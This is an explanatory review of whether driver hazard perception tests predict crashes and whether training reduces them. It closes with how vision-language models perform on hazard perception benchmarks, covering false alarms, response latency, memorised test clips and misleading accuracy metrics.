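
Researchers can choose a pass mark with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well each possible mark would separate drivers who crashed from drivers who did not. For each mark, they plot *T*, the share of crashed drivers who would fail, against *F*, the share of crash-free drivers who would fail. A useless test gives a straight diagonal line, because any mark would fail the same share of both groups. A common rule is to pick the mark where the curve is furthest above the diagonal, which is where *T* − *F* is largest.

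Suppose 2,000 invented drivers take a response-time test, and 225 of them crash in the following year. Anyone slower than the mark fails:

| Pass mark | Crashed drivers who fail (*T*) | Crash-free drivers who fail (*F*) | *T* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 189 of 225 (84.0%) | 1,438 of 1,775 (81.0%) | 3.0 points |
| 6 seconds | 125 of 225 (55.6%) | 875 of 1,775 (49.3%) | 6.3 points |
| 7 seconds | 65 of 225 (28.9%) | 444 of 1,775 (25.0%) | 3.9 points |
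| 8 seconds | 23 of 225 (10.2%) | 160 of 1,775 (9.0%) | 1.2 points |

The best of these marks is 6 seconds, which 1,000 drivers fail and 1,000 pass. Of those who fail, 12.5% crash, compared with 10% of those who pass. Drivers who fail are therefore 25% more likely to crash, as in Queensland. But 875 of the 1,000 drivers who fail do not crash, and 100 of the 225 who crash had passed. If you picked one crashed driver and one crash-free driver at random, the crashed driver would be slower about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a test that predicted nothing.

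A test this weak would be a poor reason to ban anyone. Keeping all 1,000 failing drivers off the road for a year would stop 125 of them from crashing, but for each of those it would also ban seven who would not have crashed. The test could still be useful across a whole population. If some form of help lowered the failing drivers' risk to that of the others, 25 fewer drivers would crash, or about 11% of the total.

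If researchers choose a pass mark in this way and then measure the difference in crashes with the same drivers, the test will seem to predict crashes better than it does. Some of the difference at the best mark will be due to chance, just as it is when test builders keep the clips that happen to separate novices from experienced drivers. Setting the mark with one group of drivers and checking it with another is fairer.

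### Older drivers and smaller studies

The link looks stronger among older drivers. Horswill, Anstey and colleagues (2010), in *The crash involvement of older drivers is associated with their hazard perception latencies*, tested 271 people aged 65 and over. Those who took longer than 6.68 seconds on average to respond to hazards, a cutoff also derived from a ROC curve, were 2.32 times as likely to report a crash in the previous five years (confidence interval 1.46 to 3.22). Adjusting for how much people drove made almost no difference.

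Part of the difference from Queensland may be real, because failing sight and slower thinking probably make older drivers' abilities vary more. But the sample was small, and the drivers had to remember crashes from up to five years earlier. They also took a "useful field of view" test, which measures how briefly people can see a display and still take in objects both at its centre and towards its edge. Those who failed it were 2.70 times as likely to have crashed. Each test accounted for some of the variation in crashes that the other did not.

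Most of this evidence comes from response-time tests. Raftery and Wundersitz also cite a prediction test by Horswill, Hill and Jackson (2020), on which drivers who had been in crashes did worse than those who had not.

Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues discuss crash risk in *Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers* but did not test whether scores predicted crashes. They gave 147 Australian drivers aged 17 to 27 a test of how quickly they detected hazards, along with several measures of attention and memory. Only a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as forgetting appointments, was related to response time. People who reported more lapses were slower, but all the measures together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in response time. The researchers infer that such lapses may matter for crashes because response times do. This doesn't follow, since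 lapses can be weakly related to response times, and response times weakly related to crashes, even if lapses are unrelated to crashes.

As part of a trial of hazard perception training, Thomas and colleagues (2016) compared the test scores of Californian drivers aged 16 to 18 with police records of their crashes over a year. Neither the scores from before the training nor those from after it correlated with crashes. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, the training covered only nine scenarios, and people clicked on danger areas in sequences of still pictures. If the test used similar material, the result is stronger evidence against short tests of this kind than against filmed tests with 30 hazards. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every hazard perception test predicts crashes.

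### Why the link is weak

Crashes are rare, so even careless drivers usually get through a year without one, and careful drivers occasionally crash through bad luck. Researchers need about 2,500 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 10% and 12.5%. Only 22 of Goodhew and colleagues' 147 drivers reported a crash. If the slower half had a 25% higher risk, we would expect about 12 of those 22 drivers to be in the slower half and about 10 in the faster half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

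Many crashes also have little to do with how well the driver anticipates hazards. Raftery and Wundersitz cite being hit from behind, sliding on a slippery road, and driving drunk or tired. Such crashes reduce the relative difference in crash rates between good and bad scorers. Suppose 10% of people who pass and 12.5% of people who fail have a crash that better anticipation might have prevented, and another 5% of each group are hit from behind. The crash rates become 15% and 17.5%, so people who fail are 17% more likely to crash than people who pass, instead of 25%.

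The British figures fit this explanation, since both reductions were larger for accidents in which the driver accepted some blame. But drivers decided for themselves whether they were to blame, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect really differed between the two kinds of accident.

No source of crash data is complete. People forget crashes or prefer not to mention them. Police reports avoid the problem of memory but miss many minor crashes, which leaves fewer to analyse. Wells and colleagues' respondents, for example, reported less serious crashes that would not have appeared in official records. Reporting errors unrelated to test scores mostly make a real link harder to detect. If the errors are related to scores, they can also create a false link, for instance when conscientious people both practise for the test and remember their crashes better.

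Studies of licensed drivers also cover a narrower range of skill than there is among everyone who takes the test, which tends to weaken the correlation between scores and crashes. SWOV points out that people who fail a licensing test can't drive alone, so nobody can compare their crashes with those of people who passed. Even the lowest scorers in the British comparison had eventually passed, according to Raftery and Wundersitz. By the time the worst candidates reach the road, they may have practised or had more lessons, so their earlier scores may no longer reflect their skill.

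Finally, the test gives full marks to a driver who foresees a hazard but would have been going too fast to stop.

### Counting hard braking instead of crashes

Heavy braking is much more common than crashing, so researchers can study it with fewer drivers and in less time. It also often happens because a driver noticed a hazard late. Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019) recorded drivers with inexpensive dashcams and found that their test scores predicted how often they braked heavily (*Computer-based hazard perception test scores are associated with the frequency of heavy braking*).

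Raftery and Wundersitz describe a similar study by Botzer and colleagues (2019), who used a phone app to record the braking of 33 students for six weeks. Students who did worse on the hazard perception test braked hard more often, though the sample was small. Men also braked hard more often than women, but only seven of the students were men, so that comparison is weak.

These recordings don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are an imperfect substitute for crash data. A driver who has seen a hazard may still brake hard because they were driving fast or following too closely. Hard braking is also sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs out from behind a van. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't brake for it, so a very unobservant driver could have little hard braking on record until their first crash. The evidence suggests that test scores are related to everyday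 driving, but it doesn't measure how many crashes a better score would prevent.

### Age, mileage and speeding

Driving experience predicts crash risk much better than a test score does. Helman and colleagues' 2010 review describes a study by McCartt and colleagues in which 911 American high school students reported 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles of licensed driving, and about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. The rate fell by more than three-quarters, whereas the difference between low and high scorers in Britain was about a tenth. In Nova Scotia, records of 40,661 new drivers show that their collision rate fell by 33% between the first month and the sixth.

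Age matters too, but much of its apparent effect comes from inexperience. Young drivers in developed countries typically have twice the fatality rate of older ones, according to the same review, though most inexperienced drivers are young. Cycling Weekly's *Young drivers not learning fast enough to avoid collisions with road users* quotes an estimate that experience lowers an average 17-year-old's crash risk by 36%, while growing older lowers it by only 6%.

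People who drive further have more chances to crash, but they also gain experience faster, so their risk per mile falls. Studies of test scores have to account for both effects. Otherwise, a poor scorer who hardly drives could look safer than a good scorer who drives every day.

Speeding is harder to compare because researchers usually group it with other violations. TRL researchers found that speed, violations and inattentiveness were all associated with new drivers running into other vehicles, most strongly in the first year. De Winter and colleagues pooled samples and found a correlation of .13 between self-reported violations and accidents. In the invented example of 1,000 drivers who pass and 1,000 who fail, the correlation between failing and crashing is only about .04. The comparison is rough because a single pass mark ignores differences among the drivers who pass and among those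 who fail. People who report their violations and accidents in the same questionnaire may also be similarly candid about both, which would raise the .13.

Violations can't explain why new drivers become safer, however. Wells and colleagues found that new drivers' reported violations rose over their first three years, while their risk of a collision fell. Helman and colleagues conclude that the benefit of experience outweighed the worsening behaviour. Better hazard perception may be part of that benefit. In Queensland, the difference in crashes between good and bad scorers remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and amount of driving, so an insurer who already knew all three would still learn a little from the score.

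## Does training in hazard perception reduce crashes?

A hazard perception score can predict crashes even if raising it prevents none. An insurer could still use such a score, but training is only worthwhile for a government that pays for it if raising drivers' scores makes them less likely to crash.

If conscientious learners practise harder for the test and also drive more carefully afterwards, their higher scores would be associated with fewer crashes even if the test measured only diligence. Coaching a careless learner to the same score would not make him careful. In Queensland, each extra second of response time was associated with 21% more crashes in the following year. If slow responses caused those extra crashes, a course that made drivers a second faster would cut their crashes by about 17% (1 − 1/1.21). The course would prevent fewer crashes, and possibly none, if slow responses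 are partly a sign of carelessness.

Policy advice can blur this distinction. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Predicting high-risk drivers* summarizes an American study that found a link between test performance and driving risk, and suggests that states could use the results to consider requiring or rewarding training. The study, the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), also reports that training raised average test scores from 40% to 63% and that drivers kept the skill 65 days later, but a course could achieve both without preventing any crashes.

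### What the training involves

*Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes two common exercises. In a commentary exercise, learners watch film shot from the driver's seat and say where they would look and what they would monitor. They then watch the clip again with an expert's commentary and find out what they missed. For example, an expert would mention the man with the phone while he was still some way from the kerb. A prediction exercise works like a prediction test, except that learners then hear an expert's predictions and see how the scene ended.

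Other courses focus on where to look. Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer program based on research at the University of Massachusetts, teaches new drivers to check places that could hide another road user. A Dutch simulator course gives learners immediate feedback on where they look, and later lets them experience virtual crashes.

These methods raise test scores. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that training improved drivers' hazard perception by 0.78 standard deviations on average. An effect that size means the average trained driver would outscore about 78% of untrained drivers. The results varied widely with the kind of training and the skill measured. Courses in which people had to do something worked more consistently than courses they only watched.

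On Britain's official hazard perception clips, drivers with at least ten years' experience scored less than half a standard deviation higher than learners. A short course can apparently raise a score by more than a decade of driving does, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. But a learner who has taken the course is not necessarily a safer driver than someone with ten years' experience.

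The gains can also fade quickly. In a 2013 experiment described by Horswill and colleagues, commentary and prediction exercises each improved novices' scores immediately, but neither had a significant effect a week later. Novices who did both kinds of exercise kept part of the gain. The researchers therefore designed a longer course of six half-hour sessions, at least a week apart, that mixed several kinds of exercise. About ten weeks after finishing the course, novices in a randomised trial still made better predictions than untrained drivers, and their performance had not declined significantly. They had also not become more confident, which matters because overconfident drivers may take more risks.

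Skills learned from film do not always carry over to the road. Horswill and colleagues cite a study in which training made novices search more widely both on film and in real traffic. Three to six months later, the effect remained on film but was no longer significant on the road. In another study, about eight months after RAPT training, drivers on a real road were still more likely than untrained drivers to look at places where a hazard could be hidden.

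Few researchers have checked whether training in hazard perception reduces crashes. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, describes a 2015 review of 19 studies of training for drivers under 21. Hazard perception improved in all 19, but none of the researchers looked at crashes.

### A trial with 5,251 new drivers

*Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) examined crashes. The researchers recruited 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at one of six licensing offices. The offices alternated weekly between training all participants with RAPT and giving them only its initial test. Assignment was not quite random, but the two groups were similar in the characteristics the researchers could check.

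The trained drivers identified an average of 1.98 of the nine main hazards before the training and 6.77 afterwards. The untrained drivers did not retake the test, so some of that gain may have come from practice.

Over the following year, training had no significant overall effect on crashes. It did seem to affect men and women differently. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men (p = 0.019), while trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.457). The average number of crashes per driver was:

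| Drivers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 16 | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Men aged 17 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| Men aged 18 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| Women aged 16 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Women aged 17 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| Women aged 18 | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The result for men deserves some weight. One of the researchers' stated questions was whether the effect differed by sex, so they did not search through many groups until one showed an effect. The difference in effect between men and women was also statistically significant. In New South Wales, too, failing the hazard perception test was linked to crashes in men but not in women.

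There are stronger reasons to doubt that the training prevented crashes. Nobody has convincingly explained why the same lesson would protect men but not women, and the benefit does not appear among 16-year-old men, although that group is small. Training had no detectable effect on how soon drivers first crashed or on their traffic violations. The strongest reason is that drivers whose scores improved more did not crash less, as they should have if the course prevented crashes by teaching people to anticipate hazards. However, a nine-item test may be too crude to identify who learned most.

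A safer estimate combines the results for men and women, giving more weight to the more precise one. By this estimate, trained drivers had about 11% fewer crashes, with a 95% interval from 25% fewer to 6% more. This is mildly encouraging but also compatible with no effect.

NHTSA has proposed a larger trial of RAPT in two states. It would invite an estimated 20,000 new drivers, give a comparison group a placebo course, and examine six months of crash records. At the Californian crash rate, about 4.5% of untrained drivers would crash in that time. Even if all 20,000 took part, training would have to prevent at least about 18% of crashes for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction.

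### Driver2020

The British government paid for a trial of several voluntary ways to make new drivers safer. *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 16,214 learners who signed up, most of them after reading a leaflet that came with their provisional licence. The researchers randomly assigned 3,851 learners to be offered hazard perception training and 4,075 to a control group that was offered nothing. The rest were offered either a logbook app to encourage driving practice or an education course.

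The hazard perception training consisted of three online modules of about 35 minutes each. Learners could take the first when they booked their theory test, the second when they booked their practical test and the third when they passed it. Only 412 people, or 11% of those offered the training, completed at least one module. Of these, 131 completed two or more, and 42 completed all three.

The pandemic then disrupted the trial. Recruitment ended in March 2020, shortly before the first lockdown, and the authorities suspended driving tests for months at a time. Only 54% of the learners passed their driving test during the trial. The researchers wanted 2,036 drivers in each group, but only 769 in the training group and 925 in the control group completed all four surveys. The disruption affected both groups, so it should not have favoured either, but it made any difference between them much harder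 to detect.

For the main analysis, the researchers added a few people who had answered by phone and left out those who had not driven. In their first year, the 769 drivers in the training group reported 185 collisions and the 914 controls reported 240, or 0.24 and 0.26 per driver. After the researchers adjusted for mileage, age, sex and the pandemic, the training group had about 6% fewer collisions, a difference far from statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 26% fewer collisions to 18% more.

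### What an offer of training can show

Weekley and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, comparing everyone in the training group with everyone in the control group, whether or not they had trained. Because the training was offered at random, the groups should have started out alike in caution, motivation and everything else. The analysis therefore estimates what would happen if the government offered the same course to similar learners and let them choose whether to take it. On this evidence, the government should not expect a measurable fall in collisions.

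The analysis is much less informative about people who actually take the course. If they would otherwise have crashed as often as everyone else, and the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, then

*effect of the offer = take-up × effect on people who train*

Of the 769 drivers who completed every survey, 218 (28%) had done at least one module, a higher share than among everyone offered the course. If the course prevented a fifth of its users' collisions, offering it would have reduced the group's collisions by only about 6%. The researchers expected 15% of drivers to have a collision. At that rate, they would have needed about 27,000 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% reduction.

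Dividing the observed 6% reduction by take-up gives an estimate of about 23% fewer collisions among people who trained, but the interval runs from over 90% fewer to over 60% more. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether the course prevents most of its users' collisions or leads them to have considerably more.

Comparing the controls with only the people who trained would avoid the dilution but lose the benefit of random assignment. People who trained were more likely than those who did not to be in full-time education, and more of them lived in the least deprived quarter of areas (36%, compared with 26%). Weekley and colleagues chose controls with similar characteristics to the trained drivers, but they could not match people on how much they cared about becoming safe drivers. The trained group was also too small for a reliable comparison of collisions, so the researchers compared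 other measures.

One of these was speeding, which drivers rated from 0 (never) to 100 (all the time). In the first three months after passing, trained drivers averaged 11.4 and the matched controls 14.3. The executive summary swaps these two figures, but the detailed results make the direction clear. By months seven to twelve, the averages were nearly the same, at 17.7 and 17.4 respectively.

The early difference is weak evidence that the course made people drive more slowly. Over the whole year, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.75). Only the change in the gap over time was significant, and only just (p = 0.045). That change was not significant among people who had done two or more modules, although there were fewer of them. Trained drivers also reported about as many near misses as the controls. Even so, in *Driver2020*, their summary of the whole project, Helman and Weekley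 (2024) count the hazard perception training among the most promising of the five measures in the trial, but warn that most effects were very small.

### Cameras and trackers in the car

In a separate randomised trial, researchers measured driving directly instead of relying on drivers' own accounts. They installed dashcams and GPS trackers in novices' own cars and recorded a month of ordinary driving. Half the drivers then took a six-week online course that included more than a hundred clips of real crashes, and the recording continued for two more months. Drivers who took the course braked hard less often, sped less and over-revved their engines less.

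This is the best evidence that training can change how people drive when no instructor is present. It is less clear that the drivers improved because they anticipated hazards better. Over-revving has little to do with noticing a pedestrian, so the course may have made people drive more gently generally, perhaps because the crash clips frightened them. Drivers who had taken a safety course may also have tried harder to drive well on camera. More cautious driving could prevent crashes whatever its cause, but two months is too short to tell whether it lasts, and in Driver2020 the difference in reported speeding did not last.

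### How a licensing test can help without teaching anything

A licensing test can prevent crashes even if nobody learns anything from it, because people who fail can't drive alone until they pass. By then they are a little older and have often had more practice. Raftery and Wundersitz similarly describe the contribution of testing as ensuring a minimum level of skill.

Keeping weak candidates off the road probably has a limited effect on the crash rate of those who get a licence. In the earlier example of 2,000 invented drivers, permanently refusing a licence to the half who failed would lower the crash rate among those still driving by only 11%. Selection has a much smaller effect in real tests, because most people who fail try again and pass. If the British test did reduce new drivers' accidents by about 11%, much of the benefit probably came from what learners did to prepare. Austroads'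 road safety manager likewise predicts in *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety* (2026) that testing will encourage learners and instructors to spend more time on scanning the road and spotting hazards.

### Teaching to the test

Preparation can also raise scores without making anyone safer. A learner can practise pressing the button again as a hazard develops, or learn to recognize the scenes that test designers favour. Neither habit helps when a pedestrian on his phone steps into a real street. In *A brief and unsupervised online intervention improves performance on a validated test*, Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2021) found that a brief online exercise raised scores on a hazard perception test used for licensing. Some of that gain may be real skill, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

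Coaching of this kind would also make the test worse at screening out weak drivers. If scores follow a normal curve and 20% of candidates would fail without coaching, raising everyone's score by 0.78 standard deviations would cut the failure rate to about 5%. If the whole gain came from test technique, three-quarters of those who would have failed would now get their licences without being any safer. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that training may raise pass rates without reducing crash risk, but say the question needs more research.

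Learners may be more interested in passing their tests. Driver2020's researchers found in interviews that believing a course would help them get a licence encouraged people to use it. Those who did the hazard perception training passed the theory test in an average of 1.19 attempts, compared with 1.37 for the matched controls. Most of them stopped after the first module, which was timed for the theory test. Pandemic test delays may partly explain this, because many learners never reached the point at which they could take the later modules.

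A Dutch study also found that hazard training was followed by better exam results but not by fewer reported accidents. In *Training for the unexpected*, Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026) followed people who learned to drive partly on simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some took a hazard awareness course of about four hours, while others used simulators that did not offer it. In the trained group, 64% passed the practical driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52% of the others. The trained group also needed about four fewer hours of lessons on the road. But in their first year of driving alone, 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the others reported an accident.

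Kuipers and colleagues suggest that the course taught people to detect hazards but did not change the safety margins they chose. The accident figures are too imprecise to support that explanation over others. Only 124 trained drivers answered the question about first-year accidents, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points in favour of the training to 7 points against it. The researchers did not assign people at random, and some of the untrained group had learned to drive before the course existed, when teaching and exams may have differed. The lead researcher works for the company that makes the simulators, but that would be more likely to bias the study towards finding a benefit.

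If the course did help people pass sooner, it may also have increased their risk, since they started driving alone with less practice on real roads. Weekley and colleagues note that some education courses have put young people at greater risk by getting them licences earlier. A course can therefore improve anticipation without reducing crashes if it replaces some of the experience that makes new drivers safer.

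## How AI models score on hazard perception tests

Vision-language models often fail hazard perception tests because they report hazards in scenes where nothing dangerous develops, whereas learner drivers lose marks mostly by responding late. When researchers gave GPT-4o clips from official British test material, it reported a hazard in 93% of the frames that contained none. Some newer models raise far fewer false alarms but also miss many real dangers. These scores don't show how well the best current models would do, because most of the published tests used small or old models.

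### Turning a film into questions

A person watches a clip once, at normal speed, and presses a button, but most vision-language models receive a series of still frames. To run a response-time test, a researcher takes frames from the clip at fixed intervals and writes a prompt that defines a hazard. The model gets the frames in order, usually with a few seconds of earlier frames for context, and after each new frame it answers whether a hazard is developing. The time of the first "yes" inside the scoring window counts as the response time. For a prediction test, the researcher sends only frames from before the cut-off and asks once what will happen next.

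Scoring a model by the time of its first "yes" overstates its performance, because the film stops while the model works out its answer, whereas a person's score includes the time taken to think and press. In the invented clip of a parked van pulling out, the scoring window runs from 20 to 25 seconds. A model that first answers "yes" to the frame at 21.4 seconds would earn 4 points under the British rule. If it needed 2.35 seconds to produce that answer, a real driver would get the warning at 23.75 seconds, when it would earn only 2 points.

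Asking a model the same question about every frame also makes a false alarm more likely. A one-minute clip with a frame every 0.2 seconds produces 300 answers. If a model wrongly said "yes" to 1% of harmless frames, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of harmless clips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Errors on neighbouring frames usually go together, so the real figure would be lower, but the problem is still serious in practice. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a warning system built on CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a driving hazard on the road". The system gave an alert at some point in every hazardous clip, but also in 66% of ordinary ones. When the researchers also required a match with a more specific kind of hazard, it gave false alarms in 30% of ordinary clips and detected slightly fewer hazards.

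The spacing of the frames affects scores too. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested more than 25 models on short sequences of frames, using basic questions such as whether the car was turning or speeding up. Accuracy was 50.7% with frames 0.2 seconds apart and 59.2% with frames one second apart, probably because closely spaced frames look almost identical. Going from one frame to three or four helped, but adding more did not. Frames a second apart may be easier for a model to interpret, but the wide spacing is a drawback in a response-time test. The shortest scoring window in the Czech test lasted 1.84 seconds and would contain only one or two such frames.

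Image quality can change the result. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) degraded 2,000 street images in seven ways and checked whether CLIP's classification switched between hazardous and safe. Motion blur changed 24.2% of classifications, mostly from hazardous to safe. Covering part of the image changed 17.8%, mostly from safe to hazardous, so a grey box placed over a clue could trigger a warning by itself. Ordinary image compression changed 10.8%, averaged over five strengths, so a tester who shrinks files to save money may change the scores.

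Finally, a model's training data may have included the test clips. Much of the material in these tests comes from public websites or older research datasets, and companies train models on large amounts of public data. Learner drivers also practise, but they don't usually see the exact exam clips with the answers. A new model's high score on an old public test could therefore come from memorisation, and the only reliable check is to test it on unpublished footage.

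### GPT-4o on the British clips

*Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, by Pei, Wu and colleagues, replicates the British test most closely. The researchers took 54 DVSA-published clips with official answers, shortened them around the hazards, and extracted a frame every 0.2 seconds. They tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini, which could refer back to as many as 30 frames. They defined a developing hazard for the models, gave examples such as merging vehicles and crossing pedestrians, and asked for a 1 if there was a hazard or a 0 if there wasn't. After answering 1, the model also had to describe the hazard, assess the threat and recommend an action.

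GPT-4o passed the theory questions, averaging 88.2% against a pass mark of 86%, but did much worse on the clips. The table compares both models with an imaginary program that answers "hazard" to every frame. Precision is the share of flagged frames that contained a hazard.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Always "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous frames flagged | 270 of 272 | 265 of 272 | 272 of 272 |
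| Harmless frames flagged | 1,139 of 1,223 | 962 of 1,223 | 1,223 of 1,223 |
| Precision | 19.2% | 21.6% | 18.2% |

GPT-4o's precision was only one percentage point higher than the program's. Sensitivity (d′), estimated from the counts, was about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 1.15 for GPT-4o mini. Both models could therefore tell hazardous frames from harmless ones to some extent, but they needed very little evidence to answer "hazard". These estimates are rough because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and GPT-4o missed only two hazardous frames.

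Pei and colleagues also gave each model a score out of 270, or five points per clip. This looks like the British scale but works differently. They treated a run of flagged frames as one alarm and compared it with the official hazard period:

*overlap score = time in both ÷ time in either*

If an alarm starts two seconds before a one-second hazard and ends when the hazard does, the overlap score is 1/3. GPT-4o earned all 270 points when an overlap of 0.2 counted as a match, about half at a threshold of 0.5, and 35 at 0.7. The British pass mark is 59% of the available points, so whether GPT-4o passed depended on a threshold that the human test doesn't have.

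An overlap rule also penalizes early warnings, because an alarm that starts well before the official hazard period overlaps with it less. Pei and colleagues meant to reward early detection, but their reported totals are always five times the number of matched hazards. Every match therefore earned full marks, presumably because the alarm was already on when the hazard period began. In the real test, DVSA gives zero to candidates who click continuously, and a model that flags 93% of harmless frames does much the same.

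The shortened clips were easier in one respect, because they had many fewer harmless frames than full clips that the models could wrongly flag. If the frame counts cover all 54 clips, the shortened clips averaged about 5.5 seconds, whereas official test clips last about a minute.

Some of the false alarms look reasonable. In one example, GPT-4o reported that a pedestrian standing on the pavement near the kerb might be about to cross, and advised the driver to slow down and be ready to stop. An instructor giving a commentary might mention the same person. The model's mistake was to treat every such possibility as a developing hazard. Pei and colleagues suggest that it lacked training on driving, that its safety training had made it overcautious, or that their prompt encouraged caution. They did not test these explanations, so we don't know how much a prompt that penalized false alarms would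 have helped.

### Predicting a hazard before it is visible

A model can score on a response-time test by recognizing a hazard that is already in view. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, by Liu, Yan and colleagues, rules this out with PotentialRiskQA, the closest thing to a prediction test for models. It contains 523 scenes filmed from the driver's viewpoint in which a visible precursor leads to a hazard that appears later. In one scene, the brake lights of the car ahead come on before any reason for it to brake is visible. The precursor appears a median of 1.63 seconds before the hazard and about 2.9 seconds before the collision or near miss.

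The model receives five frames that cover two seconds and end before the hazard becomes visible. It must describe the scene, identify the precursor and the danger it implies, and recommend an action. A larger model, Qwen-VL-max, then scores each part of the answer from 0 to 3 against an account that human experts helped write, and the researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

Liu and colleagues tested seven small open models, trained them on three-quarters of the scenes and on other driving data, and compared their scores before and after on the same unseen scenes, about 78 in all. Here are the largest model from one family and a small one from another:

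| What the marks are for | Qwen3-VL 8B, before and after | InternVL3.5 2B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the danger | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Avoiding unsupported claims of danger | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Recommending an action | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.27 → 0.81 |

The scores for identifying the danger have a margin of error of nearly 0.1, so the larger model's gain could easily be chance. The smaller model's gain is less likely to be. All seven models improved at least slightly, but even the best averaged less than half the available marks.

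The models improved most at recommending an action, though this may be weak evidence of anticipation. Every scene in the test leads to a hazard, so slowing down is nearly always sensible, and a model can learn to recommend it without working out why. Harmless scenes with similar early signs, such as a car braking for an ordinary red light, would expose this shortcut. Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than caution. When the researchers fed the trained model's internal representations to a separate route planner, the planner's overall score rose from 67.1 to 71.1. The simulated car had fewer at-fault collisions and made more progress along its route.

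The marking may also be unreliable, because models from the Qwen family helped write the reference answers, took the test and marked it. A Qwen marker might give higher marks to answers phrased like its own, although an InternVL model scored highest for identifying the danger. Liu and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows what an experienced driver would score with the same five frames.

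Slow answers would be a problem even for a model that predicted well. The trained 8B model took 2.35 seconds to give its full answer on a powerful graphics processor, and the untrained one took about two seconds only to name an action. In the typical scene, the hazard would already be in view before either answer arrived. After the full answer, little more than half a second would remain before the collision, and a car going 30 mph takes longer than that to stop. A 4B model gave its full answer in 1.49 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but a benchmark that reports only the content of the answers doesn't measure it.

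### Scores that a fixed answer can match

A high accuracy score means little unless it is compared with the score for giving the same answer every time. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 still pictures of roads in Bangladesh. The models' accuracy in judging whether a picture contained a major hazard ranged from 88.0% to 89.2%. But 445 of the pictures contained a hazard, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 89.0%.

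The models also had to say whether the risk was immediate or latent. A latent risk was one where danger might emerge later, even if the road user involved was already visible. The best model, InternVL3-8B, was right 12.4% of the time and the worst, MiniCPM-V 4.6, only 1.6%. Answering "latent" every time would have scored 80.8%. MiniCPM-V 4.6 never answered "latent" alone. It called 217 of the risks immediate and the other 283 both immediate and latent.

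Scores so far below what always giving the same answer would earn suggest that the models applied the labels differently from the people who wrote the answer key, rather than guessing. People can disagree about how to label a still picture because it doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Four undergraduates labelled 125 pictures each, and two of them then reviewed the whole set, so there is no measure of how often independent labellers would agree. Still, the models consistently treated a danger that might develop as one that was already happening, as GPT-4o did with the pedestrian in the green jacket.

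Average accuracy can also hide the most important errors. InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy on severity, at 61.2%, but identified none of the 58 high-severity cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named a rickshaw or electric rickshaw as the main hazard in 426 of the 500 pictures, about twice as often as the answer key.

In *NuRisk*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the risk from each nearby road user on a six-point scale, using a sequence of overhead traffic diagrams. The best untrained model was right 33% of the time, and a 7B model trained on the task reached 41%. Most of the road users in the full dataset fall into the two safest categories. If the test questions have a similar mix, a model that always chose the more common of those two would be right more than a quarter of the time, and perhaps more often than the trained model. The correct ratings come from a formula based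 on distance and time to collision, so a distant pedestrian looking at his phone would get a low-risk rating. The test therefore measures how well models judge distance and motion more than how well they foresee mistakes.

### Measuring how early a model warns

Computer scientists have worked for about a decade on a related task called accident anticipation, mostly with specialized models. Such a model scores the danger in each frame of a dashcam video and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers evaluate the model by how often its alarms are right and how early they come.

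Average precision measures whether the alarms are right. The researcher lowers the threshold step by step and records two figures at each step: recall (*R*), the share of accident clips that set off an alarm, and precision (*P*), the share of alarms that come from accident clips. Average precision adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

*AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ*

A perfect model scores 100%. A model that rates every clip as equally dangerous scores the percentage of clips that contain accidents, so 50% shows no skill on a test where half the clips do.

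Mean time to accident measures how early the alarms come. If the accident happens at time *T* and the danger score first crosses the threshold at time *t*, the warning time is *T* − *t*. Researchers average this over the accident clips that set off an alarm, and then usually over many thresholds. Harmless clips do not enter the calculation at all, so false alarms cost nothing. Suppose two invented models each watch 100 accident clips and 100 harmless ones, and every accident happens five seconds into the clip:

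| | Model that always warns at once | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident clips with an alarm | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless clips with an alarm | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 89% |
| Average warning time | 5.0 s | 2.0 s |

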